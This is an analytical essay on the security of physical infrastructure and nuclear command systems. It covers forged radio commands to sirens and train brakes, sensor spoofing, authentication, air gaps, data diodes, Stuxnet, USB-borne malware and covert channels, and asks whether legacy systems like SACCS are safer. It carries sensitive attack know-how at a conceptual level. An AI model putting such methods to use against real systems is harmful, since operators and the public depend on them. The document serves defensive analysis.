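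Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes the Aurora Generator Test, in which engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator that lacked such protection. They sent remote signals to the relay that connected the generator to the grid. The rapid switching threw the rotor out of step with the grid's alternating current, and the machine shook itself to pieces. The test was the first demonstration that remote signals alone could destroy an industrial machine.

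Tim Roxey, formerly of the organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, later built a prototype device to prevent this. The device, about the size of two stacked decks of cards, sits between the control system and the switches. A simple circuit monitors the alternating current and blocks any switching command that would put the machine out of step. The device has no network connection and cannot be reprogrammed, so an attacker would have to tamper with it by hand. Like the overspeed trip, it guards against only one danger, so a plant would need other devices for others.

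### Why one attack can work on many machines

A saboteur who wants to disable the mechanical trips on 1,000 turbines has to visit each one. If the turbines rely on identical software, he needs to develop only one exploit, which he can reuse with very little effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit costs $1 million to develop and $100 to use on each turbine, while sending a saboteur costs $10,000 per turbine. For ten turbines, the exploit costs about $100,000 per turbine, so the saboteur is much cheaper. The two methods cost about the same for 101 turbines. For 1,000 turbines, the exploit costs $1,100 per turbine.

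Identical software is common because powerful general-purpose chips now cost far less than custom-made simple ones. Dullien called this the anomaly of cheap complexity in a 2018 talk, which Princeton CITP's *The anomaly of cheap complexity* summarises. For most of history, complicated devices cost more than simple ones, but mass production has reversed this for computer chips, some of which cost pennies. A manufacturer who needs a simple device will usually buy a general-purpose chip and program it to behave like one. Free operating systems have had a similar effect on software. Dullien asks how research code written in two weeks ended up in a billion devices 20 years later. A box that looks like a plain switch may therefore contain the same code, and the same flaws, as many unrelated machines.

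In March 2022, shared electronic traffic control systems failed at 19 Polish railway control centers, affecting 13 of the network's 23 regional departments, according to Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. Railway companies cancelled 457 trains, and another 1,328 ran late, often by more than two hours. Mechanical signal boxes also break down, but 19 would be very unlikely to fail at the same time.

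Software can also hide behaviour from a machine's owners. Zubrzycka-Wasil, who works for Poland's audit office, describes a dispute over a batch of 30 trains, some of which would not run after an independent company had serviced them. The company hired hackers to study the trains' computers, who reported finding code that immobilised a train under certain conditions, such as when it had spent more than ten days at a competing repair shop. The hackers suspected the manufacturer of planting the code, an allegation that the audit office did not investigate. A purely mechanical brake would not contain a hidden rule about where the train had been.

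An exploit does not automatically spread to every copy of a program, because the attacker has to reach each machine and owners often configure the same software differently. Radio attacks can also affect many machines at once, even those with no software worth exploiting.

### Sirens that responded to the right tones

At 11:42 p.m. on Friday, 7 April 2017, all 156 of Dallas's outdoor warning sirens went off. They sounded for about an hour and a half (WFAA, 2017). The city first blamed a malfunction, then a hack. By Monday, officials had established that someone had broadcast the tones that activate the sirens. The city manager, T.C. Broadnax, said it was "a radio system, not a computer issue," according to Government Technology's *Culprit Broadcast Signal That Triggered Dallas' Emergency Sirens*, a reprint of a Dallas Morning News report.

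Much like a pager, each siren had a receiver that turned it on when a transmitter broadcast the right series of tones. The receivers could not reliably tell the city's transmitter from anyone else's. Accounts differ on why. A city spokeswoman told the Dallas Morning News that the original purchase did not include encryption, because nobody at City Hall knew that such an attack was possible. WFAA reported that city staff had not set the system to use an encrypted signal, which suggests that the option existed.

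Such an attack had happened in 2012, when an unauthorised signal set off seven radio-controlled sirens in Lemont, Illinois. Officials there responded by encrypting the signal, and Dallas did the same within 48 hours. Broadnax announced "extra encryption and other security measures" in the City of Dallas' *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system* (2017) and began a review of other critical systems, including the water supply and emergency dispatch.

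Encryption alone may not be enough. If the encrypted command to sound the sirens is the same every time, an attacker can record it and play it back without understanding it. To prevent this, engineers add a value that changes with each message, such as a counter or the time, and program the receiver to reject repeats. Dallas did not publish the details of its repair, so outsiders cannot judge whether it prevents this kind of attack.

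### Trains that stop for any transmitter

Polish trains have an analog radio system called Radio-stop, which lets railway staff halt trains in an emergency. The stop command is a short series of tones, and the system cannot check who sent them. Gizmodo quoted the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying that even teenagers could imitate the signal with cheap equipment.

False signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in Poland over a weekend in late August 2023, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters reported that false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions the following Tuesday. By then, police in Białystok had arrested two men, one a serving police officer.

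The effects were small compared with those of the electronic failure of 2022. Ireneusz Merchel, who headed the company that runs the tracks, said in a statement carried by Radio Kraków that false stop signals were fairly common and delayed passenger trains by less than a minute to about 15 minutes. He insisted that they never endangered anyone. Radio-stop can only make trains brake, and a stationary train is usually safer than a moving one, so the design limited the harm a forged command could do.

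Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW, 2025) took a more serious view of a later case. In April 2025, it announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, and said he had created a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. Stopping is a safe response only if every place where a train might stop is safe. Merchel had an obvious interest in reassuring passengers, but the agency also had reason to stress the importance of its arrest.

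The remedy was to replace the analog radios with digital ones. Merchel estimated the cost at about 200 million złoty, most of which the train companies would pay. The track company had planned to make the change gradually, but sped it up after the attacks. In January 2025, the infrastructure ministry told parliament that new receivers for both analog and digital signals would allow the stop command to be encoded, which "should eliminate" unauthorised use (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The ministry could not say when the new digital network would be finished, because the track company was in mediation with its contractor over the schedule.

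The first lines switched to the digital network in December 2025. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced an extension the following February that would bring the network to about 1,500 of a planned total of roughly 13,800 kilometers of track. The company said the network "significantly limits" the risk of false stop signals, a more cautious claim than the ministry's.

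### Brake commands with a checksum

American freight trains once ended in a caboose, a wagon from which crew members could watch the rear of the train. Railways replaced it with a radio device that reports conditions at the rear to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. On 10 July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that an attacker could forge those commands. According to the latest version of the warning, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), this could stop a train suddenly and disrupt traffic, or cause the brakes to fail.

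This equipment is digital, but its designers protected its messages only against accidental errors. Each message includes a checksum, a number the sender calculates from the rest of the message with a known formula. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that noise has damaged the message. But an attacker can use the same formula to give a forged message a correct checksum. Authentication requires a calculation that outsiders cannot repeat because they lack a secret key.

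The industry had known about the problem since at least 2005, when someone reported it to the Association of American Railroads, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits, found it in 2012 and later learned of the earlier report. Smith said the association wanted real-world proof, which would have meant interfering with an actual train's brakes. The other researcher, Eric Reuter, found the flaw independently and presented technical details at a hacking conference in 2018.

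Smith and the government disagree about the danger. Smith says that an attacker with less than $500 of equipment could take over a train's brake controller from far away, cause derailments or "shut down the entire national railway system." Chris Butera of CISA replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. He also thought a widespread attack would probably require many people across the country.

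Butera is probably right that it would be hard to stop the whole railway, since a radio signal has a limited range and trains are spread over a continent. His other points are less convincing. Reuter had already made technical details public, and CyberInsider reports that an attack could work from several miles away, so an attacker would not need access to the tracks. CISA knew of no one who had exploited the flaw.

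The remedy is new equipment. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, said it planned no software fix because the weakness lies in the protocol itself. CISA's general advice to use firewalls and keep equipment off the internet does little against a forged radio signal. The railroads planned to begin upgrading about 70,000 devices in 2026. Smith estimated this would take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion, or at least $100,000 per device. His figure is either too high or includes much more than the devices.

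### Deceiving a sensor

An attacker can also falsify the measurements that commands depend on, rather than the commands themselves. Sensors convert a physical quantity, such as motion or heat, into a voltage, and anything else that produces the same voltage will look like a genuine reading.

Radio waves can insert false signals into an analog circuit because its wires act as antennas. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes, Clark and colleagues (2013) aimed low-power radio interference at devices that measure very small voltages. From one to two meters away, they inserted false sound into a microphone's signal. They also made implantable heart devices in open air withhold a pacing pulse or prepare to deliver an unnecessary shock. When they put the heart devices in salt water, which conducts electricity somewhat as the human body does, the range fell to about five centimeters. The danger to patients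 was therefore much smaller than the open-air result suggested.

Sound can cause false readings in sensors that contain moving parts. An accelerometer chip measures motion by tracking a tiny weight on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes the weight vibrate. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse, Xu and colleagues (2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could distort the readings of 75 percent and control the output of 65 percent. With a $5 speaker, they made a fitness tracker count false steps.

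Both teams' results show that the analog part of a system can be its weak point. In the accelerometers, the flaw was in components that process the signal before it becomes digital. A fully analog controller connected to the same sensor would respond to the same false voltage. Both teams used small consumer or medical devices at close range, so their results do not show that anyone could deceive a missile-warning satellite or a reactor's pressure gauge in this way.

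Cryptography does not help here, because the reading is already false when the computer encrypts or signs it. Shielding the wires helps, and so does comparing sensors that work on different physical principles, as American crews do with infrared satellites and radar. Software can also provide some protection. Trippel and colleagues proposed two defences that change how a program samples the sensor's output and need no new hardware, but a purely analog system could not run them.

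### Why authentication usually needs digital processing

In a common method of authentication, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender puts the key and the message through a long calculation that produces a short number, called a tag, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the tags match exactly. Changing a single bit of the message produces a completely different tag. With a 32-bit tag, an attacker who does not know the key has one chance in about 4.3 billion of guessing correctly. Many systems use longer tags.

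Analog circuits are poorly suited to authenticating messages. Noise slightly changes every voltage, so two circuits never produce exactly the same result. This does not matter in a speed gauge, where a small input error causes a small error in the reading. In authentication, a tag that is almost right must fail as completely as a random one, because otherwise an attacker could improve a forgery step by step. Analog devices respond smoothly to changes in input, which makes them easy to test but poor at authentication. The receiver also has to store its key exactly and remember which messages it has already accepted.

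People can authenticate messages without a machine, as American launch crews do with launch orders. This works for a rare message that two trained officers can check by hand, but people could not check every brake command on a railway this way. A mechanical combination lock also checks a code, but anyone who learns the combination can use it again.

Engineers can do the calculation without software by building it into a hard-wired digital chip that nobody can reprogram, as long as the owner can still change the secret key. But if mathematicians find a weakness in the method, the owner has to replace the chip. Most manufacturers use a programmable processor because it is cheaper and easier to update.

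An operator who replaces a digital radio link with a simple analog one to keep out hackers may also lose the ability to reject forged commands. Poland's railways have been moving from analog to digital radio for this reason. The ministry also mentioned a cheaper option, changing the tones so that they are harder to imitate, which might deter pranksters but would not stop someone who recorded the new signal.

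Adding authentication can introduce new vulnerabilities, because the code that checks messages must process input from unknown senders. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) examines the software libraries that protect most web traffic and many industrial connections. It argues that any library with two common features, certificate-based authentication and session resumption, contains the building blocks of a weird machine. This argument is about what such a library could be made to compute, which is far short of an attack on a working system. Still, a flaw in the authentication code could give an attacker a way in that a simple tone receiver does not have.

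Whether this risk is worth taking depends on what the device does. Anyone with a suitable radio can try to forge an unauthenticated siren or brake command, whereas an attacker must first find a flaw in authentication software and then learn to exploit it. Authentication is usually worth the extra code for equipment that must accept remote commands. A mechanical overspeed trip accepts no commands, so it has nothing to authenticate, and adding a processor would only introduce software that attackers could exploit.

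## Air gaps: what isolation stops and what it does not

Authentication protects a system that has to accept outside messages. Isolation is the other main defence. If no outside network reaches a computer, a remote attacker cannot send it an exploit. Weinstein and Rossi both gave this reason when interviewers asked why the old launch computers were safe.

### Air gaps, closed networks, firewalls and data diodes

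*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. In the glossary's example, data crosses the gap when a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

A closed network is a group of machines that exchange data over private lines and, at least in theory, only with each other. It may fill one room or span a continent. Even if an air gap separates it from other networks, the machines inside are still connected, so an intruder who reaches one can try to reach the rest.

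A firewall connects two networks and blocks any traffic that its rules forbid. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes firewalls as typically the main protection for industrial equipment. A firewall's rules are software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall may be able to change them.

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. An ordinary fibre-optic link has a light transmitter and a light sensor at each end. Engineers can make a diode by removing the transmitter from one end and the matching sensor from the other, as *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains. Software at the receiving end then cannot send a reply over the link, because that end has no transmitter.

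Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 and covered the unwanted transmitter with electrical tape. Reliability was the difficulty, because a receiver that cannot reply cannot request missing data. One simple transfer program succeeded only 93.89 percent of the time, and almost all the losses occurred because the receiving program was too slow. Other programs became reliable once the researchers configured them properly.

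The direction of a data diode determines what it protects. A nuclear plant can point one outward so that office staff can read the reactor's temperature but cannot send commands to the reactor. A military network can point one inward so that unclassified reports can enter but secrets cannot leave, although malicious code can also enter.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker may need to get code into a system, get data out of it, or control the code while it runs. Isolation affects each differently.

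| Boundary | Getting code in | Getting data out | Steering the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Possible through permitted traffic or a flaw in the firewall | Possible in the same ways | Possible, often in real time |
| Air gap | Needs a carried device, an insider or an infected part | Needs a carried device, an insider or a covert channel | Usually slow, because each order has to be carried in |
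| Outward diode | Not possible over this link | Possible | Not possible over this link |
| Inward diode | Possible | Not possible over this link | Orders can go in, but no reply comes out |

Isolation obstructs a spy twice, because the spy has to get code in and then get data out, but a saboteur may only need to get code in, provided the code already contains everything needed to do the damage.

### Stuxnet

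Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, which had no internet connection. Borja describes Stuxnet as allegedly the work of the Israeli and US governments. According to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, the security company Symantec found that a flaw let it run from an infected USB drive without anyone opening a file. It could also spread over local networks and in the project files that engineers use to program industrial controllers.

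Nobody has publicly established who took Stuxnet into the Natanz enrichment plant. Symantec traced the infections it could reconstruct to five organisations with a presence in Iran, so the attackers may have infected contractors and waited for one of them to carry the worm inside. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get it into the plant. Both accounts could be true, since the attackers released several versions.

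Once inside a computer, Stuxnet searched for Siemens controllers connected to a particular arrangement of equipment, and it did no physical damage unless it found them. At Natanz, the controllers ran centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in thin rotors. The rotors normally turned about 1,064 times a second. Symantec found that the program waited for weeks, then raised the speed to 1,410 turns a second for 15 minutes. This increased the force on the rotors by about 76 percent. Weeks later, the program slowed the rotors almost to a stop, then sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate dangerously.

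An earlier version closed valves to raise the gas pressure. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, concluded in 2013 that this version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators during the attack. The later version suspended the controller's usual program, so the screens kept showing the last normal speeds. Langner thought experienced staff might still have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

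The best-known damage estimate comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. It used international inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The inspectors counted the machines but did not establish why Iran had removed them, and this centrifuge model often broke down anyway. Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Iran kept increasing its stock of enriched uranium, and estimates of the delay to its program range from almost none to about two years.

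Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz, but the gap made the attack much harder. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and had to program the sabotage in advance, because they could not count on reaching the code later. Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz, which led to its discovery. Lindsay cites it as evidence that governments will sabotage nuclear facilities with malware and that doing so is difficult.

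### Agent.btz

In 2008, the Pentagon found a worm called agent.btz on its secret and top-secret networks. According to Borja, US officials thought an authorised user had probably broken the rules by plugging an infected USB drive into a classified computer. The Pentagon then banned USB drives on all its networks for more than a year.

In an interview excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, Henkel, then a junior member of the Air Force, gives a plausible explanation for why people broke such rules. He said that pilots began planning a mission on one computer, took the data on a disc to a classified system, and then put the disc in the aircraft. They later used USB drives, some of which the Air Force bought from local shops in Kabul. Henkel said that enemies noticed and began supplying infected drives to vendors in the region. His account shows that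 the pilots could not do their work without moving data across the gap, though it is one man's recollection and does not show that agent.btz came from such a shop.

The worm could collect information and contact remote servers. From a network with no outside connection, it could not reach those servers directly, so any stolen data would have had to leave another way. A 2016 US government report attributed the worm to one or more Russian groups, though specialists disagree about which ones.

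### How often attackers use removable media

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malicious programs built to cross air gaps. All of them used USB drives and were designed for spying, although at least one could also sabotage equipment. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or files that Windows opened automatically. About half could only send data out, so the attackers could not give them new commands. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as stealing certain files.

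ESET's sample probably exaggerates the importance of USB drives. The study included only programs that communicated with their attackers across the gap, so it would have left out a sabotaged component that did its damage without reporting back. It also included only programs that somebody had found. ESET relies on data from its customers' computers to discover new attacks, and isolated computers do not send any.

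Spies still used removable drives in later cases. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that targeted isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least 2019. The group also attacked a government organisation in an EU country between 2022 and 2024.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) analyses tools used by a group backed by North Korea. One tool hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which infect the next computer when someone clicks them. Another leaves commands in a hidden folder on the drive and collects the results when the drive returns. The attackers can therefore control their code across an air gap, but only as often as someone carries the drive back and forth.

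Industrial companies report a wider range of routes. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 24 percent named removable media as a way attackers first got in, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 30 percent named the supply chain and 44 percent devices exposed to the internet. The survey covered industrial networks in general, many of which have no air gap, so its figures are not comparable with ESET's.

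Some networks that look isolated have forgotten or poorly guarded links. In June 2026, the security company Sygnia described a Chinese spying group that had reached a network with no internet access. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* explains that the group broke into a public web server and used it to reach an internal server that could connect to the isolated network. The oldest traces dated from 2016. The Czech report calls this network air-gapped, but the network does not meet Shirey's definition because the servers passed commands across the boundary automatically.

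### Leaking data by sound, light and radio

Researchers have also shown that an infected computer can send data across an air gap without a drive. In one method, malicious code changes the speed of the cooling fan to represent ones and zeros, and a nearby microphone picks up the sound. Engineers call this a covert channel because it uses a part of the machine not intended for communication.

*xLED* (2017) and *LED-it-GO* (2017) list the speeds researchers have achieved. *SPECTER* (2026) adds a method that switches the power to a USB device on and off. The last two columns below show how long each channel, at its highest measured speed, would take to send a 256-bit encryption key and a one-megabyte file (eight million bits).

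| Channel | Highest speed | Approximate range | 256-bit key | One-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from USB wiring | 4,800 bits per second | 5 to 10 meters | 0.05 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 0.06 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Loudspeaker | Under 100 bits per second | 15 meters | More than 2.5 seconds | More than 22 hours |
| USB power | 1 bit per second | Attached device | 4 minutes | 3 months |
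| Fan noise | 0.25 bits per second | 15 meters | 17 minutes | 1 year |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 centimeters | 32 hours | 114 years |

Even a slow channel could leak a key or password, but most are too slow to leak a large archive in a useful time. All these methods require a nearby receiver and malicious code on the isolated computer, so an attacker can use them to get data out only after getting code in. ESET found no publicly confirmed case of spies using one, perhaps because USB drives work well enough.

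Eavesdroppers can sometimes pick up a machine's accidental signals without infecting it. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that a US military cipher machine, which had no software to infect, gave off a small burst of radio energy each time it scrambled a letter. Engineers then listened to a working Army cipher center from about 80 feet away and recovered roughly three-quarters of its messages within hours, Hindustan Times reports. Governments still shield rooms used for secret work against this kind of leak.

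### Isolating a nuclear command system

A complete air gap would make NC3 useless. Warning centers need satellite and radar data within seconds, too quickly for anyone to carry it to them on a disk. Missile silos have antennas that receive launch commands from aircraft, and the missiles constantly report their condition to launch centers. Slower work, such as targeting, also brings in new data. Borja writes that planners build a targeting package for the entire land-based missile force every month.

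Some of these openings are more dangerous than others. An Emergency Action Message is short, so the equipment that reads it can reject anything that does not fit a strict format. The task is harder for warning software, which must combine data from several satellites and calculate where a missile came from and where it will land. Dullien's work shows that data can act as a program if the software that reads it has the right flaw. An attacker may not need to run code, since a false signal that looks like a missile could mislead even a perfectly isolated warning center.

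Data diodes could protect some of these links. A diode between a radar and a command post, for example, would stop an intruder at the command post from using that link to tamper with the radar, but it would not stop false readings from the radar. A single diode also could not replace a link that has to carry commands one way and status reports the other.

Spare parts can carry preinstalled malicious code across an air gap. Borja warns that companies often design, make and assemble computer components in different countries, and that hidden features are almost impossible to find once they are built in. The attacker would still have trouble controlling such a part, so the part would have to act on a preset condition, like the code that hackers reported finding in Polish trains, or respond to something in the data the system normally receives.

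Isolation also gives attackers more reason to recruit insiders. The head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, said that because its networks were air-gapped, "insider threat is being generated." An insider can still bring a cyberattack into an air-gapped network, so he went too far in saying that the air gaps made such an attack impossible.

Isolation is still useful because a few difficult routes are much easier to guard than many easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each remote attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If the attacker instead has to smuggle in a drive, each attempt might have a 5 percent chance, but the attacker might get only three attempts before someone notices. The overall chance is then about 14 percent, even though each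 attempt is 50 times more likely to work.

Lindsay's analysis supports this argument. Like the sceptical experts Chatham House cites, he thinks it is extremely difficult to gain remote access to NC3 or control it secretly. Isolation keeps out most criminals and makes it harder for a foreign government to study the system. But a government may be willing to spend years on a single attempt, and even a small chance of success is serious when nuclear weapons are involved.

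AI may increase the value of isolation. Story and den Besten note that it is speeding up the discovery of unknown software flaws, which should make remote attacks easier. It does less to help attackers get a drive into a guarded building.

### Slow repairs and poor monitoring

The air gap that keeps attackers out also makes the system harder to maintain. Someone has to check every software update and carry it in by hand, and the same would apply to updates for an AI model running inside. Maintenance on nuclear missiles is delayed further because crews need permission from higher authorities before they take one out of service. Borja therefore expects known flaws to last much longer in these weapons than in ordinary computers.

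Attackers have exploited such delays. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas said in Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* that many of the 17 sets of programs used flaws that already had patches. An owner who installs patches promptly forces the attacker to find a new flaw or use a less efficient method. But each update has to be carried across the gap, so the owner must make sure the update is genuine and the drive carrying it is clean.

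Isolation can also make an intruder harder to find and remove. In the case Sygnia investigated, the intruders had altered the software that checks users' identities, and a mistake in replacing it could have locked out the legitimate administrators. The network had no internet access, so the investigators could not download clean copies. They built a replica of the whole system and tested each repair on it first.

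An outward diode can solve part of the monitoring problem by letting an isolated system send its activity records to outside specialists without giving them, or anyone who hacks them, a way in. The specialists still depend on records from a computer that may be infected, and they have to send someone inside to fix any problems they find.

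## Are old systems safer than new ones?

The best-known old computer network in American nuclear command is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which carries Emergency Action Messages to the nuclear forces. Lieutenant Colonel Rossi considered it secure because of its age. Auditors have cited it as an example of equipment the government needs to replace.

### A network with parts of different ages

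In 2016, SACCS had 175 users and cost $5.6 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2016). It ran on IBM Series/1 computers and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Its programs were in assembly language, which spells out a computer's individual operations. Such programs are fast and need little memory, but they are hard to maintain and typically work on only one make of computer.

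The parts of SACCS differ in age. The Air Force dates the program to 1963 and had the network fully working in January 1968, but IBM introduced the Series/1 in 1976. In June 2019, the Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. That was almost two years later than it had told GAO to expect.

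Rossi made his remark about IP addresses in October 2019, four months after SACCS stopped using floppy disks, so he can't have thought the disks were keeping hackers out. SACCS was also digital and programmable, so its security record is evidence about isolation, and perhaps about age, but not about analog control.

Even the isolation is less complete than Rossi's remark suggests. SACCS exists to send and receive messages, even if it does so without IP addresses. Officials from several weapon programs made an argument similar to Rossi's, telling GAO auditors that their weapons typically had no direct connection to the internet. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) points out that weapons have less obvious inputs, such as radio and radar receivers.

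### Why a small, rare system can be hard to attack

Many old systems do very little, which is a better argument for their safety than the lack of an IP address. A network that only passes short messages can use a small program, which has fewer places for mistakes. If the hardware is rare, an attacker will also have trouble finding a machine to practise on, and few living programmers will know the software well.

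Lin argues in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that software grows more complex because users always want computers to do more, such as work faster, offer more options and exchange data with other systems. Complex software contains more flaws, and these are harder for testers to find because there are more parts, settings and interactions to check. Going from five components to 50, for example, raises the number of pairs that can interact from 10 to 1,225.

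Lin quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said in 1980 that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no flaws, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

To illustrate how much a program's size could matter, suppose that every 1,000 lines of code have a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. A program of 10,000 lines would then have about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one such flaw. A program of a million lines would almost certainly contain at least one and would average ten. Lin notes that the F-35, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs, needs at least 8 million lines.

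But programmers who never expected an attack may have made more mistakes per line. If the old program's rate of flaws were ten times higher, its chance of containing at least one would rise from 10 percent to about 65 percent. A small program is therefore safer only if its programmers were reasonably careful or somebody has checked it since.

Lin also allows for exceptions. Better programming tools can let programmers add functions without making the code harder to understand, at least for a while. Some functions are worth the added complexity, such as the sensors that keep a nuclear weapon from exploding until it has experienced the physical conditions of a real delivery. Lin would start by defining the few functions that nuclear command cannot do without. A bomber crew's ability to report battle damage or receive new targets during a mission might not be among them.

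Supporters of old systems also point to their record. Hayat Alvi of the US Naval War College, speaking in a personal capacity, asked The Record, "Why try to change something that has worked for decades?" Lin partly agrees, because engineers have spent decades fixing the faults that appeared in the old command system, and a new system would need decades of use to build as long a record.

An old system's long record of reliable operation is good evidence that it resists accidental faults, but weaker evidence that it resists attacks, because attackers deliberately look for the unusual inputs that ordinary use rarely produces. Suppose that a program fails only when it receives one particular 32-bit number, out of about 4.3 billion. If it receives a million random numbers a year, the chance of a failure in 30 years is about 0.7 percent, but an attacker who has studied the code can send that number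 on the first day.

Lin also attributes less of the system's security to its age than Rossi does. Senior military leaders consider the cyber threat to today's NC3 "fairly minimal," and Lin attributes this mainly to the way the system is connected. It already contains many new components, but these still communicate over old, dedicated point-to-point links, with few connections to the rest of the military or the civilian world. If Lin is right, the Air Force could replace every old computer in the system without losing much security, as long as it kept the links separate. But in 2014, the head of Strategic Command told Congress that the command was working to replace those links with a network that uses internet protocols.

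### Borja's case against relying on age

Borja accepts that floppy disks make an attack harder. They are difficult to buy and hold little data, so a malicious program has to be small and has few other files to hide among. Computers also don't run programs automatically from a floppy disk the way they sometimes do from a CD or USB drive.

But none of this makes an attack impossible. Criminals distributed the first known ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, on floppy disks in 1989. Borja adds that malicious programs have not grown much since then and could still easily fit on a floppy disk.

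The small capacity of the Series/1's disks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because most modern malicious programs would not run on the computer even if they fitted. They contain instructions for a different kind of computer, so an attacker would have to write and test a new program. However, The Record reports that the military often bought spare parts for its Series/1 computers on eBay, so other people could presumably buy them too. The software and the network layout would be much harder to obtain.

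Borja also objects that technicians add newer devices to a system as it ages, and these may open routes into a network whose designers never planned for today's attackers. Borja adds that the designers may not have had to meet any security standard, and that it may be unclear how to judge their work by current standards.

Old systems also become harder to maintain as parts and skills grow scarce. The Defense Department told GAO in 2016 that replacement parts for SACCS were hard to find because they were obsolete. The Social Security Administration has rehired retired employees to work on its old benefits software. Lin described the scarcity of knowledge as a protection when he told The Record that very few people still know how to get at the old nuclear systems. But the same scarcity also makes it harder for owners to find someone to check the software for flaws or repair it after an attack.

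Rarity protects an old system only as long as the owner's experts outnumber the attacker's, or at least know more. If the target were important enough, a foreign government could train a small team to work on a 1970s computer for years, while the owner might be down to its last few specialists.

### What audits and tests have found

The public evidence on whether old systems are safer than new ones comes from audits and tests done for other purposes. The question would be easier to settle if someone had attacked similar old and new systems under the same conditions and published the results.

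GAO's 2016 audit was mainly about cost. The federal government was spending more than $80 billion a year on information technology, about 75 percent of it to run and maintain existing systems. GAO asked 12 agencies to name their three oldest systems and profiled one system or investment from each. SACCS was among those profiled.

This method was good for finding obsolete equipment, but GAO did not count break-ins or compare the old systems with newer ones. One profile did mention that the Forest Service's system for sending people and equipment to wildfires had vulnerabilities because it depended on an application that its maker no longer supported. However, that system dated only from 1998 and had 10,000 user accounts, so it had little in common with a closed military network. In a 2019 audit, GAO said more generally that systems can become more exposed to cyber risks as they age.

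GAO's 2018 review has much better evidence about attacks, but it covers new weapons. The auditors read reports on tests between 2012 and 2017 in which Pentagon teams tried to break into selected weapons still in development. Nearly all the major programs tested had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. Borja notes that the review included nuclear weapon systems, although GAO did not name any weapon.

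The attacks were often easy. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens. A third displayed a message telling operators to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams got in because nobody had changed the default password for a piece of commercial software, so they could look it up on the internet.

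Operators often failed to notice attacks. One team went undetected inside a system for several weeks. In another test, the attackers briefly disabled the system by restarting it, but its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system had software that correctly detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

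These results do little to support Rossi, even though the weapons were new and testers broke into many of them quickly. Leaving a factory password in place is careless whatever the age of the technology. Officials told GAO that until about 2014, the Pentagon paid little attention to cybersecurity when it bought weapons, and many programs began with no important security requirements. The tests therefore show what happens when designers ignore security, and designers of older systems may have ignored it too.

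There was also no comparison group of old weapons. Some systems had never had a cybersecurity test because they entered service before the Pentagon began to emphasise such testing. GAO said untested systems were not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones. An old system can have no known vulnerabilities because nobody has tried to break into it.

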